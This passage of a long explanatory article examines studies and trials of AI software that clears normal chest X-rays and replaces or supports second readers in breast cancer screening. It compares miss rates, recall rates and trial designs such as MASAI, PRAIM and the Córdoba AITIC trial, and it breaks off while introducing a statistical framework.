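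The study reports a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 scans. But the AI could only make such a miss on the 12,422 scans it called normal. Among those, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the more useful figure for a patient whose scan has just been cleared.

Most of the missed findings were "subtle or overlapping lesions". A chest X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so a rib, the heart or another abnormality can partly hide a small tumour. People also find these scans hard to read, including anyone who re-reads cleared scans to check the AI. Storey and colleagues suggest that services could read the scans the AI labels normal later than the others, which is a more modest proposal than leaving them unread.

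The British study compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 existing X-ray reports. Clinicians had reported 37,048 of the X-rays as normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of those, according to AuntMinnie. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. These figures imply a sensitivity of 99.1%, the same as in Copenhagen. The researchers considered 15 of the 426 clinically significant, or about one in 680 of all the scans ChestLink cleared.

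A medical student at University Hospital Birmingham presented that study, and the radiologist Aditya Kale has led a larger audit of ChestLink there. His team gathered nearly 200,000 X-rays from 2018, and the software cleared just under 15,000. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview published by the manufacturer, Oxipit, he said that the software and the original reports disagreed in 4% of cases. After a consultant radiologist reviewed the scans, the figure fell to 1%. Kale wanted the hospital to run ChestLink in the background before letting it report, and warned that a small error rate would lead to many more errors if the whole NHS used the software.

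The NHS took 7.9 million chest X-rays in the year to April 2022. If AI cleared 10.5% of them, as in Kale's audit, and one cleared scan in 680 had a significant abnormality, it would miss about 1,200 significant abnormalities a year. At the clearing and error rates in the silent trial, it would miss about 3,900. Radiologists' reports had mentioned an abnormality on every wrongly cleared scan behind these estimates, so these would be additional misses caused by clearing scans without a radiologist.

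Behold.ai's software was already in use at the two NHS trusts that Smith and colleagues studied. It returned results in about seven seconds, and outside radiologists then audited the scans it had cleared, nearly always within a day. A person therefore still read these scans, though sometimes after the normal report had arrived.

For the study, the company adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that the software cleared 20% of 4,654 X-rays requested by family doctors. The auditors found abnormalities on 36 of the 930 cleared scans but considered none of them clinically significant. That is encouraging, but 930 scans are too few to rule out a true rate of clinically significant misses as high as one in 310. The auditors also looked only at scans that the AI had called normal, which may have inclined them to agree. One radiologist did 84% of the checking.

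### What counts as a miss

Ten of the 36 abnormalities in that study were long-standing features of the bones, such as old rib fractures or an extra rib. Another nine were poor-quality images, for instance with the top of a lung cut off, which the study counted as abnormal because nobody could be sure they were normal. Staff at the two trusts said their own clinicians would not have flagged many of these. When Smith and colleagues kept the software and its scores the same but adopted a definition of "normal" closer to everyday practice, the 36 errors fell to 22 and the negative predictive value rose from 96% to 98%.

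The definition matters even more in the study by Schalekamp and colleagues. At their cautious threshold, the negative predictive value was 81% when they counted every abnormality, 94% when they excluded harmless ones, and 98% when they counted only urgent and critical ones, so a manufacturer could accurately quote any of the three figures.

Human readers' results vary in the same way. Plesner's two studies both used X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Radiologists identified 72.3% of abnormal scans in their everyday reports in the first study and 87.2% in the second. The samples were not identical, but much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined "abnormal". The first included scans with any finding, even a trivial one that a busy radiologist might reasonably leave out, while the second treated scans with only trivial findings as normal.

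The measured error rate also depends on who decides whether a scan is normal. In a study at East Kent Hospitals, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays*, a scan counted as normal only if two radiologists independently agreed that it was, so a correct clearance could be counted as an error if just one of them had doubts. Studies that treat existing reports as the truth, such as the silent trial and the Birmingham comparison, can instead undercount errors, because their miss rates include only abnormalities that a radiologist had noticed.

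The best way to learn what AI misses is to find out which patients turned out to be ill. In a British study led by Ahmed Maiter, researchers ran seven commercial AI products on 5,235 chest X-rays from family doctors' patients and checked the results against confirmed diagnoses of lung cancer. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reports that 1.4% of the patients, or about 72 people, had a cancer visible on the X-ray. The products detected between 20.8% and 77.8% of these cancers, so even the most sensitive missed about 16. Three products found more tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer.

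Those products were set to flag suspected cancer, whereas clearing software won't clear a scan that looks unusual for any reason, so it should miss fewer cancers. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* gives a closer idea of how many. AI marked 92.6% of 4,408 X-rays from lung cancer patients as abnormal, compared with 60.9% of X-rays from the general referral population. Clearing every unmarked scan would have removed 39% of the general workload and cleared about 7% of the cancer patients' X-rays.

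The same rates can be applied to the LungIMPACT trial, in which doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers among patients who had 93,326 X-rays (UCLH, 2026). AI would clear about 36,500 of those scans, including about 41 from people with lung cancer. This is a rough illustration. Some of the tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray, so a radiologist would have missed them too, and a more cautious threshold would clear fewer scans.

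### Whose misses are worse?

Radiologists also miss abnormalities, and in the first Danish study they appear to have missed far more than the AI did. ChestLink held back 616 of 617 X-rays with critical findings, while the radiologists' original reports identified 558 of 597. For all abnormalities, sensitivity was 99.1% for the AI and 72.3% for the radiologists.

This comparison unfairly favors the AI because it and the radiologists had different tasks. ChestLink only had to decide whether a scan was safe to clear, and it held back 72% of the normal ones. A radiologist who called 72% of healthy patients abnormal would also miss very little, but would send many people for needless tests.

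The second Danish study made a fairer comparison by adjusting the AI's threshold until it missed exactly as many abnormal scans as the radiologists' reports had, 158 out of 1,231. A chest radiologist then graded how serious each miss was, without knowing whether the AI or the report had made it. A miss was critical if he would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked that someone had already dealt with the finding, or explicitly called for follow-up imaging. It was significant if he would have expected some action, and insignificant if he would have mentioned the finding but expected none.

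| Seriousness of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Significant | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All | 158 | 158 |

The AI made almost twice as many critical misses as radiologists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes this to the fact that radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's condition and the AI does not. A radiologist who knows that a patient has been losing weight will look harder for a tumour and may not bother to report a worn spine.

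Matching radiologists' sensitivity is therefore not enough to make it safe for AI to clear scans. The AI had to reach 95.4% sensitivity before it made as few critical misses as the radiologists, even though at that setting it missed roughly a third as many abnormal scans in total (about 57). At the settings Plesner's group considered for clearing scans, with sensitivity of 98% or higher, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists.

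These totals don't measure how many patients would be worse off, because a miss by the AI harms a patient only if a radiologist would have caught the problem. ChestLink's one critical miss in the first study was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. The radiologist's report had also called his X-ray normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the infection, so clearing the X-ray without a radiologist would have changed little.

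In the second study, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lungs. The radiologist noticed it and sent her for a CT scan. The AI would have cleared her X-ray with its threshold set for 98% sensitivity, but would have left it for the radiologist at 99%.

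## What does a second human reader add, and can AI take that place?

A second radiologist finds roughly one extra cancer for every 1,250 mammograms she reads, or about a tenth of the cancers a screening programme detects. AI can probably find at least as many. But most of the studies behind that conclusion inferred it from scans that two people still read, and none tested how well radiologists read unaided after working with AI.

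### Why Europe has two readers and the United States one

Scotland's breast screening programme has used double reading since it began in 1990, and the practice has spread throughout the UK, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. European quality guidelines recommend two readers, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021). American programmes rarely use two, according to NIHR Evidence, a British service that summarises health research.

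The difference probably comes more from how Europe and the United States organise screening than from any dispute over the evidence. A European programme invites women, pays for the reading and is responsible for missed cancers, so it can weigh the cost of a second reader against the benefit. That cost is low. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, reported that a Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, with less than 10% of that spent on radiologists. In the United States, where the law requires only one named physician per mammogram, someone would have to agree to pay for a second reading.

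American readers also recall more women. The two American programmes in the review by Sossavi and colleagues recalled about 7% and 12% of women before they used AI, compared with 2% to 4% in most of the European programmes. A radiologist with no colleague to catch her misses may prefer to send doubtful cases for further tests.

### Extra cancers and extra recalls

The largest study of second readers, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), used a year of routine records from 33 English centres. Coolen and colleagues followed a smaller group in the southern Netherlands. The two services found extra cancers at almost the same rate but differed in what happened to recalls:

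| | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read twice | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| Cancers only the second reader found | 627 | 82 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recall rate, first reader alone | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Recall rate, two readers | 4.1% | 3.6% |

Arbitration explains the difference. The Dutch service recalled every woman whose scan either radiologist found suspicious, so the second reader added 612 recalls, 530 of them for women who did not have cancer. In England, at least one reader wanted to recall 6.2% of women, but arbitration of the disagreements reduced the rate to 4.1%. English double reading therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader would have alone.

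An average reading takes 59 seconds, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, finding each extra cancer takes about 20 hours of second reading, not counting arbitration. Nationally, second reading takes less time than talk of radiologist shortages might suggest. Norway's 95 screening radiologists spent 6.5 person-years reading 247,122 examinations in 2024, or 9% of their working time, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If half of that time went on second readings, abolishing them would free a little over three full-time posts.

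The extra cancers are also less dangerous on average. In England, invasive tumours that only the second reader found averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. About 31% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the others. Finding a cancer while it is small may save a woman's life, or it may lead her to have surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed her (overdiagnosis). The number of cancers detected doesn't show how often each of these happens.

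Some researchers doubt that a second reader is worth having. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016), Posso, Carles and colleagues studied 28,636 Spanish women. Coolen and colleagues report that Posso's team found no significant rise in detection and concluded that double reading was not cost-effective.

The benefit also depends on who the second reader is. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight Dutch radiologists, whose average sensitivity rose from 63.9% alone to 68.6% in pairs. Two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37 extra cancers. But the second reader need not be a radiologist. In Britain, radiographers, who usually take the X-rays, can train to read them. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in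 performance between the two professions. A service short of radiologists could therefore use trained radiographers to keep two people reading each scan.

Outside breast screening, the value of a second reading varies much more. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found 46 studies in which the two readings disagreed on 0.4% to 22% of cases. Reports changed most often when the second reader specialized in the relevant part of the body.

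None of the breast studies shows how a radiologist reads when no one else will read the scan. The "single reader" in the table above knew that a colleague would read the same scan. Coolen and colleagues warn that she might read differently without a second reader. If she would be more careful, the studies overstate what the second reader adds.

### Whether the readers see each other's verdicts

In some services the second reader can see what the first one decided. Cooper and colleagues studied the effect of hiding that decision, which they call blinding, in records of 1.1 million English women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. Second readers seem to have been reluctant to contradict a colleague's suspicion. Seeing that a colleague had passed the scan did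 not make them less likely to recall the woman, and they recalled 2.3% of women either way.

When two readers agree, the scan usually skips arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a weak suspicion can send a healthy woman for tests without a panel discussing her case. Centres that blinded the second reader recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Some of the difference in recall must come from the centres themselves, because their first readers also recalled fewer women, and first readers had no earlier verdict to see. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without arbitration, where sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

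An AI that reads the image by itself never has access to the radiologist's opinion, but the radiologist can see the AI's score unless the service hides it until she has decided. The trials below differ in whether the score was hidden.

### Feedback, supervision and a record of disagreements

Double reading also lets a service check how well its readers perform. If one radiologist catches a cancer that the other missed, the service learns of the miss within weeks instead of when the cancer surfaces between screens. The Royal College of Radiologists has an audit that counts these cases to detect worrying trends, and the College expects them to make up about 10% of each centre's cancers.

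Meetings about difficult scans give readers a chance to learn from each other. In Germany, at least the two readers and a head radiologist discuss every scan that either reader found suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 11.8% of scans in the PRAIM study. In the Dutch service, a supervising radiologist met every six weeks with the mammographers, who take the images, to review all the recall decisions. The supervisor also rechecked scans that a mammographer had found suspicious but both radiologists had passed, which led to 22 more recalls and the detection of six more cancers.

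The studies describe these arrangements but don't measure how much skill they build. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that researchers Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee thought regular informal meetings might improve accuracy in the United States, where radiologists usually read alone.

AI could take over some of this by pointing out cancers that a radiologist missed, which a service could also use to audit her work. But a new reader paired with AI would get an experienced colleague's opinion only on the scans that went to arbitration. If AI instead sends most scans to a single reader, readers can't learn from disagreements with colleagues on those scans.

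### AI in place of one reader

Developers hoped to replace the second reader long before today's AI. In a 2008 study of 28,204 women, one experienced reader using older detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The single reader with software recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

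ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, is the best-known test of a modern AI system as a second reader. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a scan went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist or the AI flagged it. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). One radiologist plus AI would also have recalled slightly fewer women and sent 21% fewer scans to consensus. With all three reading, detection was higher still, but 38% more scans went to consensus.

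Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used the same design for 15,356 German women and examined which cancers each reader found. Two radiologists and the AI together detected 115 cancers. The two radiologists found 105 of them, and an average radiologist plus AI would have found about 111, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three markers most targeted drugs act on. In one woman, it gave the highest score to a spot in the right breast when the cancer was in the left. The numbers are too small to show that AI is worse than radiologists at finding aggressive tumours, but replacing one radiologist with AI could increase the total number of cancers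 found while missing more of the aggressive ones.

Replacing a reader can also create more disagreements for people to settle. In an Australian simulation in Sossavi and colleagues' review, the share of scans going to arbitration rose by 15 percentage points, to about four times its previous level. The review concludes that replacing the second reader may simply move the work to arbitration, but its figures suggest that only part of the work moves. For every 100 women, the Australian design would remove 100 second readings and add 15 arbitrations. Even with three people at each arbitration, that would be 45 opinions, though each would take longer. As a rough indication of the net effect, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that replacing the second reader cut reading time by 32% in a British simulation of Google's system.

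Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies in which AI replaced one reader and found that detection was about the same as with double reading (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). Most of these studies were simulations on old scans, and several could have underestimated the AI because of how they settled disagreements. When the AI disagreed with the first radiologist, the researchers used the original arbitration decision or, if there had been none, the original second reader's decision. A cancer that only the AI spotted would therefore have been dismissed, because both radiologists had already missed it in real life.

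### GEMINI: a check on what two people passed

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reported by de Vries and colleagues, used AI after double reading. If the AI flagged a woman for recall whom the routine process had passed, people looked at her scan again. Among 10,889 women, there were 1,345 of these reviews, which led to 55 more recalls and the detection of 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine screening had found. That is one extra cancer for about every 120 scans reviewed, roughly ten times the yield of a human second reader working through a whole list. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. Four of the 11 cancers were on scans that people had already discussed in arbitration and dismissed.

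De Vries and colleagues also simulated how many human readings AI could save. In their main design, the AI would replace the second reader only when it and the first reader both considered a scan normal, and people would still review scans that only the AI found suspicious. Detection would rise by 10.4%. Human readings would fall by 31% if one person settled each disputed case, but by only 19% if three people did. The calculation assumes that a changed workload would not affect how well people read, but this kind of design raises the question of whether it would.

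GEMINI also ran into practical problems. A software fault kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, and the AI rejected another 1,260 examinations as outside its intended use. It flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the software on the mammography machines had changed. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI beforehand, but the team did not have time.

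### MASAI: one reader for most women

MASAI, the Swedish triage trial, compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading in 105,934 women. The AI set the number of readers for each scan and showed radiologists suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. The AI arm had 44.2% fewer readings, so close to nine in ten women in that arm must have had only one reader.

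| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in detection was too large to put down to chance, but the interval cancer result is less certain. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The interval cancers in the AI arm looked less threatening: 75 were invasive, compared with 89 without AI, and 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48.

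Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screens. The remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screen, or might never have caused symptoms. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

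MASAI is nevertheless the strongest evidence that a service can do without the second reader for most women, because most scans in its AI arm had only one reader. It cannot show how much removing the second reader reduced cancer detection, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on other scans and the result combines the two effects. Radiologists might have found still more cancers with both the AI's marks and a colleague. MASAI was also the only one of the five triage studies pooled by Sossavi and colleagues in which a person read every scan, so their favourable average for triage is weak evidence about this design.

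### PRAIM: scans tagged normal but still read

In the German PRAIM study, the AI tagged more than half of all scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, analysed data from 461,818 women. At least one of the two readers used the AI for 260,739 of them. The AI also had a "safety net" for scans it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist had already judged such a scan normal, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

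The safety net warning appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of these, and 204 of those 1,077 women turned out to have cancer, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only longer follow-up will show whether any of those women had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers per 1,000 and the comparison group had 5.7, with almost the same recall rate. The adjustment made the gap much wider, as the unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI software for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

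Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, or one in about 7,700. In the comparison group, the AI classified 107,164 scans as normal but nobody saw the tag, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made readers less watchful, though they recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women (1.2% compared with 1.1%). The difference in detection rates may also have another cause, because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose when to use the AI.

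Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the comparison group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read them. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading. The small difference in detection may understate what human reading of tagged scans adds, because the estimate counts only the cancers that radiologists noticed while reading quickly, and PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

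### Newer studies from Norway and France

In a 2026 study described by Yao and Chae, Moshina and colleagues ran AI on 30,724 Norwegian examinations made with tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast. Giving the AI a woman's earlier scans did not significantly improve its accuracy. The Norwegian group proposes sending only scans with a high AI score to a radiologist for a second reading, and estimates that this could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Human reading could not fall by more than half if one person still read every scan, so the 70% estimate seems to depend on leaving low-scoring scans to AI alone.

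In France, Tourasse and colleagues studied the use of AI to recheck mammograms classified as normal or benign. As in GEMINI, the AI looks for what people missed, so the first reader still reads all the routine scans.

### The British trial, and skill that nobody has tested

The largest trial so far, EDITH, is under way in the UK. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), gave its size as nearly 700,000 women. The study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives the planned number as 660,000, at about 30 centres. Women may opt out, and participants will not know which of three groups they are in. The first group has ordinary double reading. In the second, AI checks for cancers after one expert has read the scan. In the third, AI scores the scan first, then one expert reads it if the score is low and two if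 it is high.

At least one person will read every scan, and at least two will make the final decisions about cancer detection. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, adds that readers in the third group can see the AI's decision and that scans with a very high score always go to arbitration. Detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women will count as a worthwhile gain, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 will be acceptable. Enrolment was due to run from May 2026 to November 2028, with data on interval cancers to follow after more than three years.

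EDITH will record readers' performance against their experience, the number of scans they read and how long they have been reading. Its registry entry lists no test of how well they read without AI after months of using it. MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD, PRAIM and GEMINI did not report one either.

Comparing the groups in these trials would not reveal a loss of skill, because researchers assigned women or clinic days to AI and had the same radiologists read with and without it. PRAIM's radiologists typically read some scans each way, and every EDITH centre will run all three arrangements. A radiologist who had lost skill through using AI would also read worse in the double-reading group, which would hide her decline and could even make AI look better. Reading some scans without AI would also keep her in practice, and she would lose that practice in a service that used AI for everyone. EDITH could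 still detect a decline by comparing its double-reading group's results at the start with those two years later, if it can allow for changes in the women and the equipment.

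## What happens when no clinician reads low-risk mammograms?

In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, a strategy that left 64% of screening mammograms unread found more cancers than ordinary double reading. The gain came from AI support on the scans that radiologists still read. Leaving the rest unread missed 11 cancers that double reading caught. Those 11 women were still diagnosed because radiologists in the trial also read every scan in the usual way. The trial therefore cannot show what would happen to women whose scans nobody reads, or to radiologists who stop reading low-risk scans.

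### From simulation to trial

In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues estimated the harm from clearing low-risk mammograms without a clinician, in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*. Some of them worked for ScreenPoint Medical, the Dutch maker of Transpara, the software they used. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the company set the scale so that about a tenth of normal screening scans get each score.

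One study reused 2,652 mammograms that 101 radiologists had read in earlier research. It changed every radiologist's verdict to normal on the scans the AI had scored as low-risk, as if nobody had read them. Clearing scans with scores of 1 and 2 would have cut the number to read by 17% and left 1% of the scans with cancer unread. Clearing scores up to 5 would have cut the number by 47% and left 7% of the scans with cancer unread.

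These percentages are a rough guide at best. About a quarter of the scans came from women with cancer, far more than in screening. Doctors had found some of the tumours by touch or ultrasound, and those tumours may have been hard to see on any mammogram. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before.

In 2021 a team at Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba used nearly 16,000 examinations to simulate letting AI clear low-risk mammograms. AuntMinnie reported that AI could spare radiologists from reading more than 70% of the examinations without reducing sensitivity. The hospital then tested the idea on women coming for screening, in a trial called AITIC. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* predicts that reading only scans with scores above 7 would cut the workload by more than half.

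### The Córdoba trial

AITIC enrolled women aged 50 to 71 between March 2022 and January 2024. Of the 31,301 women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers. The results appeared in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account.

The trial assessed every examination in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. Under the AI strategy, Transpara cleared examinations that scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists used AI support to read those that scored from 8 to 10.

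| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The rise in detection was too large to attribute to chance. However, the recall rate rose by 14.8% in relative terms, exceeding the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both incorrectly report that recalls stayed within the limit.

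The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, which is roughly the usual rate of cancers per recall in Córdoba. Some of the extra recalls may be due to Córdoba's recall rules. It has no arbitration, and a woman returns for tests if either reader wants her to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. In England, arbitration removes about a third of the recalls requested by at least one reader, so a service like England's might see a smaller rise.

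The extra cancers were less threatening than average. The AI strategy found 35% more cancers confined to the milk ducts and 10.1% more invasive ones, which implies that about 14 of the 30 extra cancers had not yet become invasive. The invasive cancers it found also included a higher proportion of small, slow-growing tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding more of these cancers could mean earlier treatment for some women and overdiagnosis for others.

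### What leaving the scans unread cost

Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Transpara had cleared the scans for 11 of those 24. Radiologists had read the scans for the other 13 with AI support and passed them as normal.

These numbers make it possible to separate clearing from AI support. On the 11,384 scans that radiologists read under both strategies, they found 228 cancers with AI and 187 without it, a gain of 41. Subtracting the 11 cancers on cleared scans leaves the net gain of 30. The split between the two kinds of mammogram is approximate, because it relies on rounded rates:

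| | Ordinary mammograms | Tomosynthesis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 62.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Extra cancers found on scans read with AI | about 30 | about 11 | 41 |
| Cancers lost on cleared scans | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Net change | about +28 | about +2 | +30 |

The results would have been much worse if the radiologists had worked without AI support. Two unaided radiologists reading only the scans that scored 8 or more would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than the 198 they found by reading everything. The researchers were prepared to accept a loss of at most 5%.

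A service could also use AI support on the high-scoring scans and keep ordinary double reading for the others. In Córdoba, that would have found 239 cancers. Compared with this arrangement, clearing the low-scoring scans without a reader saved 39,834 readings but found 11 fewer cancers, or one fewer for every 3,600 readings saved. A second reader in England finds one cancer for every 1,250 readings. If each low-scoring scan took 39 seconds to read, as scans tagged normal did in Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists would need about 39 hours to find one more cancer. A service with too few radiologists might reasonably use those hours for other work, but it would miss some cancers.

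ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) contrasts 11 cancers missed when using Transpara with 54 missed without it. This comparison unfairly favors the AI strategy because it omits the 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using AI. The 54 missed cancers also support using AI to assist radiologists, which a service can do while still having a clinician read every scan.

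ScreenPoint adds that 91% of the cancers on cleared scans, which must mean 10 of the 11, had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. Most were subtle. If one radiologist had read each low-scoring scan, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, about six of the 11 cancers would have been found on average.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on tomosynthesis examinations. That is about one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one in 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Transpara may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or the layered images may let radiologists see faint cancers that are invisible on an ordinary mammogram. Neither strategy would have found those cancers on ordinary mammograms, so they would not have been counted as misses. In either case, the Córdoba strategy would probably save reading time at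 a service that already uses tomosynthesis, but would not find noticeably more cancers.

### What a paired design hides

AITIC was a paired trial, in which each woman's scan went through both strategies. Differences between two groups of women therefore cannot distort the comparison, and the researchers could list which cancers each strategy missed. A trial like MASAI, which assigned each woman to one strategy, can only compare totals.

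Because doctors acted on both results, the study could not use interval cancers to compare the safety of the two strategies. If Transpara cleared a scan and a radiologist spotted a cancer on it, the woman came back for tests, so her cancer could not surface later as an interval cancer. If both strategies missed a cancer that later surfaced, it counted equally against both. The 252 cancers also exclude any that both strategies missed, so the cleared scans contained at least 11 cancers.

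A paired trial also cannot show how clearing normal scans with AI affects radiologists. Across both strategies, radiologists in the Córdoba trial made 85,370 readings, 36% more than double reading alone would have required. A radiologist still read every normal scan, so the trial could not have shown whether reading fewer of them erodes skill. Radiologists working under the AI strategy also had the reassurance that colleagues were reading every scan.

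The radiologists who read mammograms unaided in the trial had used AI before. Córdoba introduced AI support for its screening radiologists in March 2021, a year before enrolment began. If they had come to rely on it, they might have read worse without it, which would have made the AI strategy look better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but the trial had no earlier baseline of unaided reading to compare with.

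### How to choose the threshold

Clearing scans that score 1 to 7 on Transpara's scale should remove about 70% of normal scans. In Córdoba it removed 63.6% of all scans. Very few of the remaining scans were from women with cancer, so the share of normal scans removed was also below 70%, which means the scale did not quite fit the local women or equipment. A service needs to test a threshold on its own scans and decide which measure to judge it by.

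Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared a commercial AI system with radiologists' original reports on 26,693 ordinary mammograms (Imaging Technology News, *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates*, 2025). The AI sorted the scans into low, intermediate and elevated risk. If it had cleared only the low-risk scans, radiologists would not have read 58% of the mammograms, which included 6.0% of the cancers. If it had also cleared the intermediate-risk scans, they would not have read 86%, which included 25.6% of the cancers.

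The negative predictive value at the looser setting was 99.8%, almost the same as the radiologists' 99.9%, although the AI missed more than twice the share of cancers that they did. Sensitivity is more informative, but a service still can't work out from it how many additional cancers it would miss, because radiologists would have missed some of the same ones. If radiologists read the remaining scans as before, overall sensitivity after clearing the low-risk group would be between 82.6% and their original 88.6%.

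Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how to narrow that range. They applied Mirai, an openly available AI model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year, to 114,229 mammograms from one American centre. Within a year of the scan, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 864 of the women. The framework compares thresholds on four measures:

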